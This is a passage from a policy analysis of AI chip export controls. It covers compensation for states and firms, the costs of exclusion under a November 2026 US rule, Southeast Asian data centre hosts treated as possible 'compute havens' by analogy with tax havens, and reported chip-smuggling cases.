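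All the tariff revenue goes to the US Treasury. Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies machines for making them, get none of it. A common agreement could put such revenue into a fund for members that give up sales. That would make the division fairer, but it would also give every member a financial interest in selling more to China. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* cites the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment that the American policy is "strategically incoherent and unenforceable". A shared fund would also be strategically incoherent if the agreement's purpose was to slow Chinese AI.

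### Export packages and Pax Silica projects

The American AI Exports Program offers partner countries complete AI systems, from chips to applications. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose such packages in March 2026. The companies earn revenue by selling the packages, and the partner gets working AI sooner than it could build its own. The programme is a side payment only to the extent that the US government adds cheap finance, diplomatic help or easier licences.

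In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht distinguishes deals by how much computing power the partner gets. The Stargate project in the UAE is large enough for almost any purpose, including training models. Stargate UK has the equivalent of only 20,000 H100s, reserved for particular uses, and other deals provide only software.

Leicht argues that developers want customers who would find it expensive to switch, and that building a data centre around one company's models makes switching expensive. But many governments buy AI infrastructure to become less dependent on foreigners. A deal can therefore increase a partner's computing power while weakening its position in the next negotiation. Leicht also warns that the worst deals would sell countries data centres they cannot use. He advises Washington to support deals that would not happen otherwise, which are usually those with countries that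 lack a rich sovereign wealth fund.

Pax Silica has distributed little money by comparison. There is $50 million for the Pax Pass cargo scheme, and Jacob Helberg announced an investor consortium in March 2026, but The National mentions no sums for the consortium. Qatar signed a memorandum on critical minerals with Helberg in November, but the Qatari account reported in Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* disclosed no financial commitments.

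None of these payments goes mainly to the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose cooperation is most needed for common controls. Their companies profit from the boom, since chips for the Gulf are also made with Dutch machines in Taiwanese factories. But the companies would earn that money without an agreement, so the profits give their governments no reason to accept new limits.

### Sharing with states that supply nothing

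A state that adds nothing to an agreement has a Shapley value of zero. Most poor countries come close to this, because they make no chips or chipmaking tools and host few data centres. The case for giving them a share has to rest on fairness, or on something they could contribute later, such as checking who rents chips on their territory.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups proposals for sharing AI's benefits by what rich states would share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money. The motives it finds behind these proposals are economic development, greater technological independence for poorer countries, and the foreign policy interests of the states that lead in AI. The best form of sharing depends on the motive.

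Chips give a recipient the most independence, because it can train or adapt its own models. But they need electricity and skilled staff, and the recipient could resell them or use them for something dangerous. Access to models is cheaper and quicker to provide, but it may add little, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by early 2025. People without a computer or a reliable connection would still gain nothing. Money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them, is the most flexible, but it doesn't give a country any say over AI, and the payments continue only as long as the donors are willing.

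One objection is that sharing spreads dangerous capabilities, since each new country with powerful chips or models is another place from which someone could steal them or use them in an attack. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it varies greatly with what is shared. Donors could start at once with basic digital infrastructure and applications for goals such as reducing poverty. They could make riskier forms of access conditional on safety rules, which would give countries a reason to adopt those rules.

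The reply is convincing for money and for models no more capable than those anyone can already download, but it is weaker for large numbers of chips. A government that accepted safety rules to get chips may later abandon the rules and keep the chips. Remote access avoids this problem because the donor can withdraw it, but that also makes it worth less to the recipient.

Donors could also coerce recipients by withdrawing access. Dennis and colleagues point out that people will judge this differently. Someone who wants poorer countries to be independent will see a defect, while a government that wants allies may see an advantage. A published standard for withdrawing access would reduce the conflict, since a recipient could lose access for breaking a safety rule but not for voting against a donor at the United Nations.

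### Companies that lose sales

A government can gain from an agreement while some of its own companies lose, and those companies may persuade it to leave. Bloomfield and Gordon propose tax credits for industries hit by export controls, both to give companies less reason to lobby against the controls and to keep them doing the research that maintains the American lead.

One objection is that compensation would be a handout to some of the richest companies in the world. On this view, companies have no right to be paid for obeying the law, and Nvidia can pay for its own research. Bloomfield and Gordon concede that the argument has some force, but reply that controls without compensation weaken the industries they are meant to protect, and that governments know how to design credits that increase research spending more than profits.

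The cost of a research credit depends heavily on its design. Suppose a chip company would spend $10 billion a year on research, but losing its Chinese customers cuts this to $9 billion, and a 10% credit would restore the lost $1 billion. A credit on all the company's research would cost $1 billion a year, mostly for work it would have done anyway. A credit only on spending above $9 billion would cost $100 million a year and give the company the same incentive to spend each extra dollar. The government would need a good estimate of what the company would spend without the credit, which the company has reason to understate.

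The cheaper credit largely addresses the objection about handouts, but the company still loses its profits from China, and $100 million a year is unlikely to stop it from lobbying to get them back. A credit large enough to satisfy its shareholders would be much closer to the handout that critics dislike. The proposal's two aims therefore conflict, and credits are easier to justify as research policy than as a way to make controls politically stable.

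Research credits would also do little for employees who lose their jobs when a supplier's sales fall, and American credits would not help ASML or Tokyo Electron. If only American toolmakers received credits, they could use the extra research to develop substitutes for Dutch and Japanese machines, and the Netherlands and Japan would lose bargaining power as well as sales. Before agreeing to stricter controls, both countries would have good reason to ask for limits on such credits, or for a common fund open to companies from all members.

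## What exclusion costs a state

A state outside an agreement would have to bear its own losses, without the research credits and common funds that would compensate members. The size of those losses depends on what the state would have had without the agreement and how far it had already planned around AI chips.

### Three baselines

Suppose an agreement partly excludes two states by letting only American cloud companies bring chips into them. The first state, the renter, has never had AI data centres, and its companies rent computing power from abroad. The second, the builder, had already approved dozens of data centre sites and laid power lines to them. The table gives invented numbers for what AI is worth to each state in a year.

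| Situation | Renter | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade in chips | 12 | 40 |
| One supplier's shifting rules | 11 | 30 |
| Partial exclusion by an agreement | 10 | 22 |
| No chips in the country | 10 | 5 |

Using AI from abroad is worth 10 to each state in every row. The renter's extra 2 under free trade reflects the chance that it will one day attract a data centre. The builder earns much more from hosting, but if no chips arrive it still pays 5 a year for unused power lines.

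Exclusion leaves the builder 18 worse off than free trade and 8 worse off than shifting rules, but 17 better off than having no chips. The renter loses 2, 1 or nothing, depending on the comparison. An excluded government that wants sympathy will compare its position with free trade, while the government restricting it will compare that position with having no chips.

Shifting rules are the most realistic baseline for a state deciding how to respond, because nobody is offering free trade in chips. Free trade is a better baseline for judging whether the world gains, but that comparison must include the attacks and military uses that free trade would allow. The last row mainly measures how much pressure producer states could apply.

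American rules have changed a lot. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Southeast Asian companies built data centres for Chinese customers because US law appeared to allow it. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether this covered renting access to the chips. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. The government dropped the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 BIS said Chinese-owned companies needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated outside the United States.

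In November BIS went further and said the 2023 rule had always applied to chips in a data centre if a Chinese company was the main remote user. It advised companies to report themselves if they had broken the rule by reading it more narrowly.

Investors who have seen the limits change will demand a higher return or build elsewhere. An agreement with somewhat tighter limits could therefore leave a host country better off than it is today, if those limits stayed the same for ten years.

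### What a state loses and what it gets for free

Licensing can delay chip deliveries, and customer checks make the chips more expensive to operate. Companies may respond by building data centres elsewhere, in which case the host state loses construction work and tax revenue. A host that keeps all its chips still loses income if its customers are no longer allowed to rent them. These losses fall almost entirely on states that build data centres.

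Slower adoption of AI can hurt both states, since companies that pay more for computing power will use less of it. But local users can benefit when data centre owners lose business. Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo, quoted in Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*, expects operators that relied on Chinese customers to have more idle capacity and face pressure on prices. A Malaysian start-up could then rent chips more cheaply.

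Losing access to cheap Chinese models may hurt a state that rents computing power more than losing access to chips. In The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, Chanana warns that American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models could make AI more expensive for businesses worldwide. The controls on compute could have a similar but milder effect by delaying new Chinese models.

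But an excluded state also shares any safety benefit of the controls without contributing to it. If controls stop a criminal group from getting a model that can hack hospitals, Indonesian hospitals are safer too. Nobody has measured this benefit for any state. It probably varies a lot, because a government that fears China's armed forces will value a delay in Chinese military AI more than a government that buys weapons from China will.

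### The American rule of November 2026

The interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is the best current example of exclusion, although it comes from one state rather than a coalition. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

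#### Renting to Chinese companies

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the site gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. If 30,000 H100s need three months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier example, 750 would need ten years. A site within the limit can therefore run models and train small ones, but it cannot train a frontier model on its own.

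The limit applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries. They include China, Russia and Iran, but also Cambodia, Haiti, the Central African Republic and Zimbabwe.

Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one site.
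- A customer from an unrestricted country counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
- The supplier must be able to produce information on how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knew of a forbidden use.
- If a data centre starts renting to a restricted company after its chips arrive, it needs permission for the new use, whoever first exported the chips.

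BIS will consider applications case by case. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, and shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. A&O Shearman note that the transition applies to sites providing a "significant volume" of compute, a term the rule does not define.

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. But Katten points out that under the rule's introduction, operators of these systems have only 90 days before they need a licence. Analysts in the Straits Times article found several other drafting errors and a loophole that still lets Chinese companies rent from data centres in the United States, though they doubt that American cloud companies would risk renting to them.

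#### Shipments to particular countries

The licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese company will use them. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with American enforcement. To use the exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, the exporter must report each month who received which chips and how many.

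The United Arab Emirates gets better terms than Malaysia, whose applicants get no presumption of approval. A&O Shearman reports that BIS will presume in favour of approval for the UAE where the exception for preapproved entities does not apply. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports from them or blacklisting companies.

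#### Chip designers

The rule can hurt a state even if it hosts no data centres for foreign customers. Companies that make and package chips now need a licence to deliver certain advanced ones, whatever the destination, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so an Israeli start-up without individual approval could pay a Taiwanese factory to make its chips and then have to wait for a US licence before the factory could deliver them. Holland & Knight expects such designers to feel the disruption immediately. American designers keep their access and may win some of the start-up's customers, which would benefit the United States, a producer state, but wouldn't improve safety.

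### The first measured effects

Share prices fell within a day. MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data centre infrastructure, were down 19.35% and 19.51% at their lowest point in trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). YTL Power, Nvidia's partner in Malaysia, fell by nearly 10%.

There was other bad news besides the rule. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation over diverted chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported the next day that YTL Power had lost an eighth of its value that week. It also reported that Malaysia was expecting new American controls, so share prices may have reflected part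 of the rule's effect before its release. Separating these causes would require comparing the shares with the wider market over several weeks, as Crosignani and colleagues did for American suppliers.

The investment at stake is large, at least as measured by approvals. Malaysia has approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($95 billion) of data centre investment since 2021, according to Latiff and Kok. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

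Malaysia stands to lose far less than $95 billion, however. Companies had already spent the money for the 55 of its 117 approved projects that were operating in November. IT equipment, mainly chips, makes up about 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, according to a Bank of America estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and most of that money goes to foreign suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that domestic construction contracts for data centres reached a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) in 2026, which is a better guide to what local builders could lose in a year.

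People in the industry disagree about how much building will stop. They estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But some Chinese customers don't need restricted chips. A source familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, said that TikTok uses its sites for ordinary processors rather than AI.

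Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect little effect on the builders they follow, whose clients are mostly American cloud companies. An analyst at RHB, another bank, expects chip orders for sites under construction or close to a contract to remain largely intact for six to 12 months. The exemption for American buyers makes these forecasts plausible for builders. The outlook is less reassuring for Malaysian companies that want to buy chips and rent them out, because they now need licences. President Trump's threatened tax on data centres abroad could also make the builders' American clients less eager to build in Malaysia.

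Financing has slowed too. A banker in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had put new deals on hold and expected the industry to wait three to six months for more clarity. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus Grid have paused plans to sell shares to the public, and AirTrunk has postponed a plan to raise $1.5 billion in Singapore. The rule is not the only cause, since the industry already faced questions about financing and returns, as The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes. The United States also blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, which gave lenders another reason to check their customers. The rating agency Fitch still expects the chip restrictions to slow data centre investment across Asia, according to The Star's *US chip curbs will slow Asia data-center investment, Fitch says* (2026).

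NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* cites an analyst who told The Edge Malaysia that an earlier American rule delayed the award of contracts by six to seven months. This is one person's estimate, but it is close to the upper end of the banker's range.

### What a delay is worth

A Carnegie Endowment model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues roughly estimates the cost of such delays. In the model, a 100-megawatt American data centre is worth roughly $10 billion, counting 12 years of operation and the business's remaining value at the end. A three-month delay reduces this value by $178 million, a six-month delay by $353 million and a one-year delay by $543 million.

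By these figures, the delay of three to six months that the banker forecast would cost $178–353 million per data centre. A delay of six to seven months, like the one after the earlier rule, would cost a little more than $353 million. If ten such data centres, totalling one gigawatt, each started six months late, their owners would lose about $3.5 billion. This is much less than the nearly $12 billion of revenue they would miss in those six months, because most of that revenue would still arrive later.

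This sum is only a rough guide, even for the owners. The model covers ten countries, none of them among the five that now need licences. It also assumes that a pause in financing delays the opening by the same amount. That may not be true in Malaysia, where data centres can wait almost three years for a grid connection, and a company that can arrange its loan during that wait may lose nothing. The individual figures are imprecise too. In the model, the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million, an uneven pattern that real projects are unlikely to follow. The researchers trust the general trends more than any single number.

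The sum also leaves out lost customers, which could matter more than delay. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue increases a data centre's value by about 8.5%. If a fall has a similar effect, an operator that had to cut prices by 5% after losing Chinese customers would lose about $850 million, more than from opening a year late.

Most importantly, the model measures what the owner loses, and the owner is often foreign. If a Singaporean company opens its Malaysian data centre six months late, Malaysia loses only some taxes, wages and local contracts for those six months. If the company builds in India instead, the company may lose very little, but Malaysia loses the whole project. The cost to a host country can therefore be much smaller or much larger than its share of the $3.5 billion.

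### Does exclusion deepen the compute divide?

Large-scale AI computing was already concentrated in a few rich countries and China before the November rule. Those who fear that exclusion will widen this divide argue that a country needs data centres within its borders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give several reasons. A host can tax and inspect sites, and can require foreign companies to work with local partners. If AI shifts income from workers to companies, a country that hosts none of those companies' activity could lose much of its tax base. Data centres may also attract engineers, whose work then attracts more investment.

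The opposing view is that most countries can meet their needs by renting computing power from American cloud companies. A hospital in Kenya can use the same model as one in Texas even if Kenya has no AI chips, and the distance to the data centre makes little difference for most uses today. The cloud company also bears the risk that its chips go out of date. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect distance to matter more as self-driving cars and industrial robots spread. Some countries also have laws that require sensitive data to stay within their borders.

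For most poor countries, the November rule changes little. It requires licences for shipments only to particular groups of countries, so a Kenyan buyer faces fewer restrictions than the Diffusion Rule would have imposed. The arms-embargoed states are worse off, because BIS refuses by default to let them buy advanced chips. But a company in Haiti can still rent up to about 750 H100s from one data centre without triggering the new licence requirement, and almost no Haitian company could use that many. Haiti's shortage of compute comes more from a lack of money and electricity than from American export law.

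In the five countries that now need licences, exclusion affects who owns the compute more than how much there is, as in Singapore. Brazil could end up with more compute on its territory but less compute controlled by its own companies. Its banks and shops would hardly be affected, but it would lose some of the profits and the chance to build its own cloud industry.

Small buyers have the best grounds for complaint. The Diffusion Rule had an exception that let each recipient outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The November rule removed the exception, so an Indonesian university now needs a licence to buy even eight chips. The security reason for removing it is that a smuggler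 could set up 20 small companies and order 1,700 chips through each. A much lower limit, perhaps 100 chips for universities and hospitals that agree to inspections, would avoid most of that risk.

Renting chips works least well for a government that wants a fallback in case it loses access to American models. The government can download an open-weight model, but it needs chips to run the model, and an American cloud company would probably obey an order from Washington even at its data centre in Jakarta. If a chip costs $50,000, as in the earlier example, a $100 million fallback for essential services would need at most 2,000 chips. An agreement could promise that many chips to every state outside the embargoed group, subject to inspection, without giving any of them enough to train a frontier model quickly.

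## How excluded states that host data centres respond

A host state that has lost easy access to chips can tighten its checks on customers to win that access back, or make money from customers that stricter hosts turn away. The better option for the state depends on why its customers came and what other hosts do.

### Havens, cheap hosts and careless hosts

A compute haven is a host state that attracts business because its controls are laxer than those of other states. Customers rarely explain why they chose a country, so a practical test is to ask how much business the host would lose if it adopted the same checks as its competitors. A haven would lose a large part of it. A cheap host, which attracts customers with inexpensive power, available land and quick permits, would keep nearly all of its business. A careless host also has lax controls, but most of its customers came for other reasons,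 so it would lose few customers other than some smugglers.

Producer states need to know whether a host is careless or a haven. A careless host may only need a better law and some trained inspectors, but a haven has to give up income, so producer states have to pay or threaten it.

Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* calls Malaysia "compute neutral" and says many people have long seen it as a critical point in China's evasion of American controls. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* quotes the investment bank Natixis, which estimates that more than 45% of data centre capacity in both Malaysia and Thailand has links to China, compared with about 15% in Singapore. Malaysia had 1,318 megawatts in operation in 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Southeast Asia’s AI boom tests data center sustainability* (2026), so its Chinese-linked capacity comes to roughly 600 megawatts.

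Much of that business would probably have come anyway. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of land and power, so companies built across the border in Malaysia instead. Malay Mail's *Power play* (2026) quotes a construction manager who credits Malaysia's standardised permits and predictable supply of power and water. Industrial electricity there costs at most half as much as in Singapore, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, a Russian trade report. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) reports that many Chinese companies use Malaysian sites to store data from their overseas shopping, video and social media services, which doesn't require restricted chips.

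Malaysia's rules were not clearly laxer than other countries' either. Before November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent chips from a cloud provider in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Chinese companies probably preferred other countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. If so, Malaysia offered them something like bank secrecy without having unusual laws. It was mostly a cheap place to host data centres, with a smaller business as a haven for companies using AI chips.

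Singapore is not much of a haven for computing because it has expensive power, little land and few Chinese-linked data centres. Its weakness is in trade, because companies buy chips there and ship them on. It is closer to a careless host, although its carelessness is partly a choice, since it declines to enforce other countries' export controls.

The United Arab Emirates attracts data centres with money, energy and fast construction. Its American chips come with conditions on who may use them, so it looks like a low-cost host rather than a haven from US rules. The Emirati company G42 casts doubt on this by offering to let foreign governments use its data centres without coming under US law. Some of those governments will want to protect their citizens' data, but any that want to escape American checks would be using the UAE as a haven.

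### Why closing havens one at a time costs more

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models a government that pays two tax havens to stop hiding its residents' money. Some of the money always stays in the country, some would go only to one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location, and the rest goes wherever it is cheapest to hide. The government sets its tax first, and the havens then set their fees.

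Suppose residents have 100 units of capital and the government can tax each unit at up to 1. Of these, 40 always stay at home, 20 would consider only the larger haven, 10 would consider only the smaller one, and 30 go to the cheaper of the two. In the model's equilibrium, the larger haven earns an average of 20 and the smaller one 16. If either closes, the other no longer competes for the 30 units and can charge as much as the tax, so the larger haven would earn 50 alone and the smaller one 40.

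The government can close both havens for 36 by offering them 20 and 16 and paying neither unless both accept, because neither can then hope to be the only one left. If it pays the larger haven 20 first, the smaller one wants 40, for a total of 60. Starting with the smaller haven costs 66. A government that has to deal with havens one at a time should therefore start with the largest, but Elsayyad and Konrad note that rich countries had signed most of their recent agreements with smaller ones.

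In this model, closing havens one at a time is never worth the price. If the government values a unit of tax revenue twice as much as a unit held by an investor, it would pay up to 48 to close both havens, which covers the joint offer but not separate ones. Closing only the larger haven would be worse than doing nothing, because the government would collect 20 more in tax and spend all of it on compensation, while the smaller haven's fees would rise from 16 to 40.

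The cost of dealing with havens one at a time grows with the number of havens. In an illustrative example, five identical hosts rent chips to customers that stricter countries refuse. Under a standard model of competition in which each host decides how much capacity to offer, each active host earns 144/(n+1)² when n hosts are active. This is not Elsayyad and Konrad's own model.

| Active hosts | Each host earns | Compute they rent out in total |
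|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 36 | 6 |

A single offer to all five hosts, void if any refuses, costs 5 × 4 = 20. Buying them out one at a time costs 4, 5.76, 9, 16 and 36, a total of 70.76, and about half of that goes to the last host. This total may be too low, because it assumes that each host expects the buyer to stop if the host refuses. A host that expected the buyer to continue and close its competitors would hold out for more.

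The last column shows how chips differ from taxes. Closing three of the five hosts removes only a fifth of the compute, because the other two expand. Producer states would still gain some safety from this reduction, whereas the government in the tax model is worse off after a partial success.

A joint offer gives every host a veto, so one government that dislikes the United States could block the whole agreement. Elsayyad and Konrad also point out that both havens might refuse a good offer only because each expects the other to refuse. They suggest promising each haven a small payment for accepting even if the other refuses. The hosts could also bargain as a group. If all five limited their capacity together, they would earn 36 in total, so the joint offer would have to rise from 20 to 36, which is still about half the cost of buying them out one at a time.

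Producer states can also threaten hosts, which need a steady supply of new chips. Elsayyad and Konrad leave threats out mainly to keep their model simple. A threat does not remove the problem, because the last open host has the most to gain by defying it. The American rule of November 2026 partly avoids this because its limit on Chinese customers applies to data centres in every country. But the rule added only five countries to the licence requirement for all shipments, so other hosts can still benefit.

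### The crackdown on tax havens after 2009

In April 2009 the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. Together, the havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, examined how depositors responded.

The Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from many countries, gave Johannesen and Zucman confidential figures on the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens. The figures were quarterly and ran from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. Johannesen and Zucman could therefore see whether French deposits in Switzerland, for example, changed after the two countries agreed to share information in August 2009. They compared such changes with changes in deposits between countries that had no treaty.

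A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Companies own much of the money in havens and had no reason to react to these treaties. If tax evaders own half of it, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%.

Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each additional treaty that a country signed increased its residents' deposits by 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, and by 1.8% in those that had also stayed out of a European scheme for taxing interest on savings. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, rose by 60%, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%.

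The 11% figure is fairly solid. Deposits between countries that later signed treaties had not already been growing more slowly, and the treaties had no effect on deposits between banks, which are unrelated to personal tax evasion. The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker. Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect the movement once they controlled for all other year-to-year changes in each haven and depositor country.

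The treaties were also weak. A government had to name a suspect before it could ask for information, and the United States made only 894 requests under all its tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. A strict treaty might drive much more money out of the havens that signed it, so any havens that stayed outside would have more to gain.

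The target of 12 treaties encouraged tax havens to do the minimum. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing for the countries that were losing tax revenue. A chip agreement that counted signatures or new laws would encourage the same response. A requirement based on counting the chips in data centres and checking who rents them would be harder to meet only on paper.

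#### Which havens comply early

Johannesen and Zucman also found that a haven was more likely to sign a treaty with a country that was close by, had a large economy and had residents with large deposits in the haven. This suggests that havens gave in first to countries with strong reasons to press them, though havens may also value good relations with large neighbours.

Johannesen and Zucman leave open why some tax havens cooperated more than others, but they suggest that giving up secrecy may improve a haven's reputation and attract other financial business. If they are right, data centre hosts with a lot of other business to protect should tighten their chip controls first. Switzerland, which had a large export industry to protect, was the first neutral state to gain privileged access to American technology in the 1980s.

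### Chinese companies' computing abroad

Data centres in Southeast Asia supply about 15% to 18% of China's AI compute, judging from two reports of the Institute for Progress's estimates. The Business Times says that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, with about two thirds of it in Southeast Asia. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian report, gives 24% and three quarters. Both forecast that the rented share will reach nearly a third in 2027, apparently without allowing for the November rule. The institute says this compute is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies disclose very little.

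The largest Chinese companies use these data centres for their most advanced work. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment reached a similar conclusion in May 2026.

Customers can rent chips from a cloud provider or install their own servers in someone else's building, according to Asia Times. They also have to get their training data to the chips. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* recounts a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres.

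In one arrangement that ServerNews describes, Aivres, a US-registered company with close ties to the Chinese server maker Inspur, helps obtain Nvidia hardware for Aolani, a data centre operator in Malaysia. Aolani then rents the computing power to ByteDance. Each step can be legal even if a Chinese company ends up training its models on chips it could not import.

These companies planned to grow much further. ByteDance's capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor was due to reach 960 megawatts by 2027, equal to nearly three quarters of all the data centre capacity operating in Malaysia in 2026. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) found that Chinese operators were also expanding in Thailand and Indonesia. Alibaba opened its sixth Malaysian data centre on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new rule.

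The United States may be an important host for Chinese developers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that China could already be increasing its AI compute by more than 60% by renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity. Rented American chips would then make up about 38% of the new total, well above the institute's estimate for all compute rented abroad. Either one estimate is wrong or they count different things. The Carnegie Endowment considers such renting likely but says there is little information about it.

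Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, The Straits Times reports. If an agreement requires other hosts to refuse them, the United States could become the last haven, as in the five-host example, even though it is leading the crackdown. That may not happen if its cloud companies are too cautious to take the business.

### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. It is under investigation over diverted chips and is now on a US blacklist. The company says its business is lawful, and the US can blacklist a company without a court finding anyone guilty.

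The chips may have been smuggled to China without the host states noticing, or they may have stayed in Malaysia while Chinese companies used them over a network, which many operators believed US law allowed. Only remote use would suggest that customers were using Malaysia as a compute haven. Inspectors could settle much of the question by counting the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, though they would also need rental records to find out who had used them.

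The case has already affected companies with no part in it. According to The Jakarta Post's *Rewriting ASEAN’s AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026), Nvidia told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while they dealt with the new rules. ServerNews reports that Bridge Data Centres had earlier removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites.

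Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is still the most careful one for smuggling as a whole. Court cases suggest how large single schemes can be. Agent Phenomenology's *Observatory*, an unsigned news digest and therefore a weak source, summarises American charges from March 2026 against three men accused of using front companies in Thailand. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 6,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's median. The same month, prosecutors accused a co-founder of Supermicro over sales to China worth $2.5 billion. At the same price per server, that would be about 88,000 chips, or 13% of the median. If these allegations are true, a few large schemes could account for much of the smuggling, and investigators would do better to follow large orders than to search for small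 ones.

Most reported cases of the past two years passed through Southeast Asia, according to Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. This is not surprising, because the region has many data centres close to China. But investigators also find more cases where they look more, so a country with no reported cases may not have been investigated.

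### What the host governments have done

A host state can adopt its own controls, make data centres disclose their customers, negotiate for trusted status, serve both sides, protest, or knowingly ignore violations. Most governments combine several of these.

#### Malaysia tightens its borders and keeps its customers

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* interprets the permit rule as a sign that the government would rather tighten controls than be known as a weak link. In November 2026 Malaysia was also working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling.

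Requiring a permit for exports does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside Malaysia, so the government could act against smugglers without losing its main foreign customers. It has continued to court those customers. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, set out Malaysia's AI ambitions in a statement that his ministry published in Chinese, which is not an official language there. Wen (2026) notes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia's professed neutrality between the United States and China has been part of its appeal to investors.

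Local banks' loans to data centres give governments in the region another reason to keep Chinese customers. Natixis found that 84% of data centres in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, rent out space for other companies' servers, and that bank loans pay for most of them. Banks from the region provided about $15 billion (31%) of the $48 billion in large shared loans for data centres since 2023. Natixis also cites a model in which the owner of a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, bought mostly with debt, has to rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. A government that expelled Chinese customers could therefore leave its own banks with bad loans.

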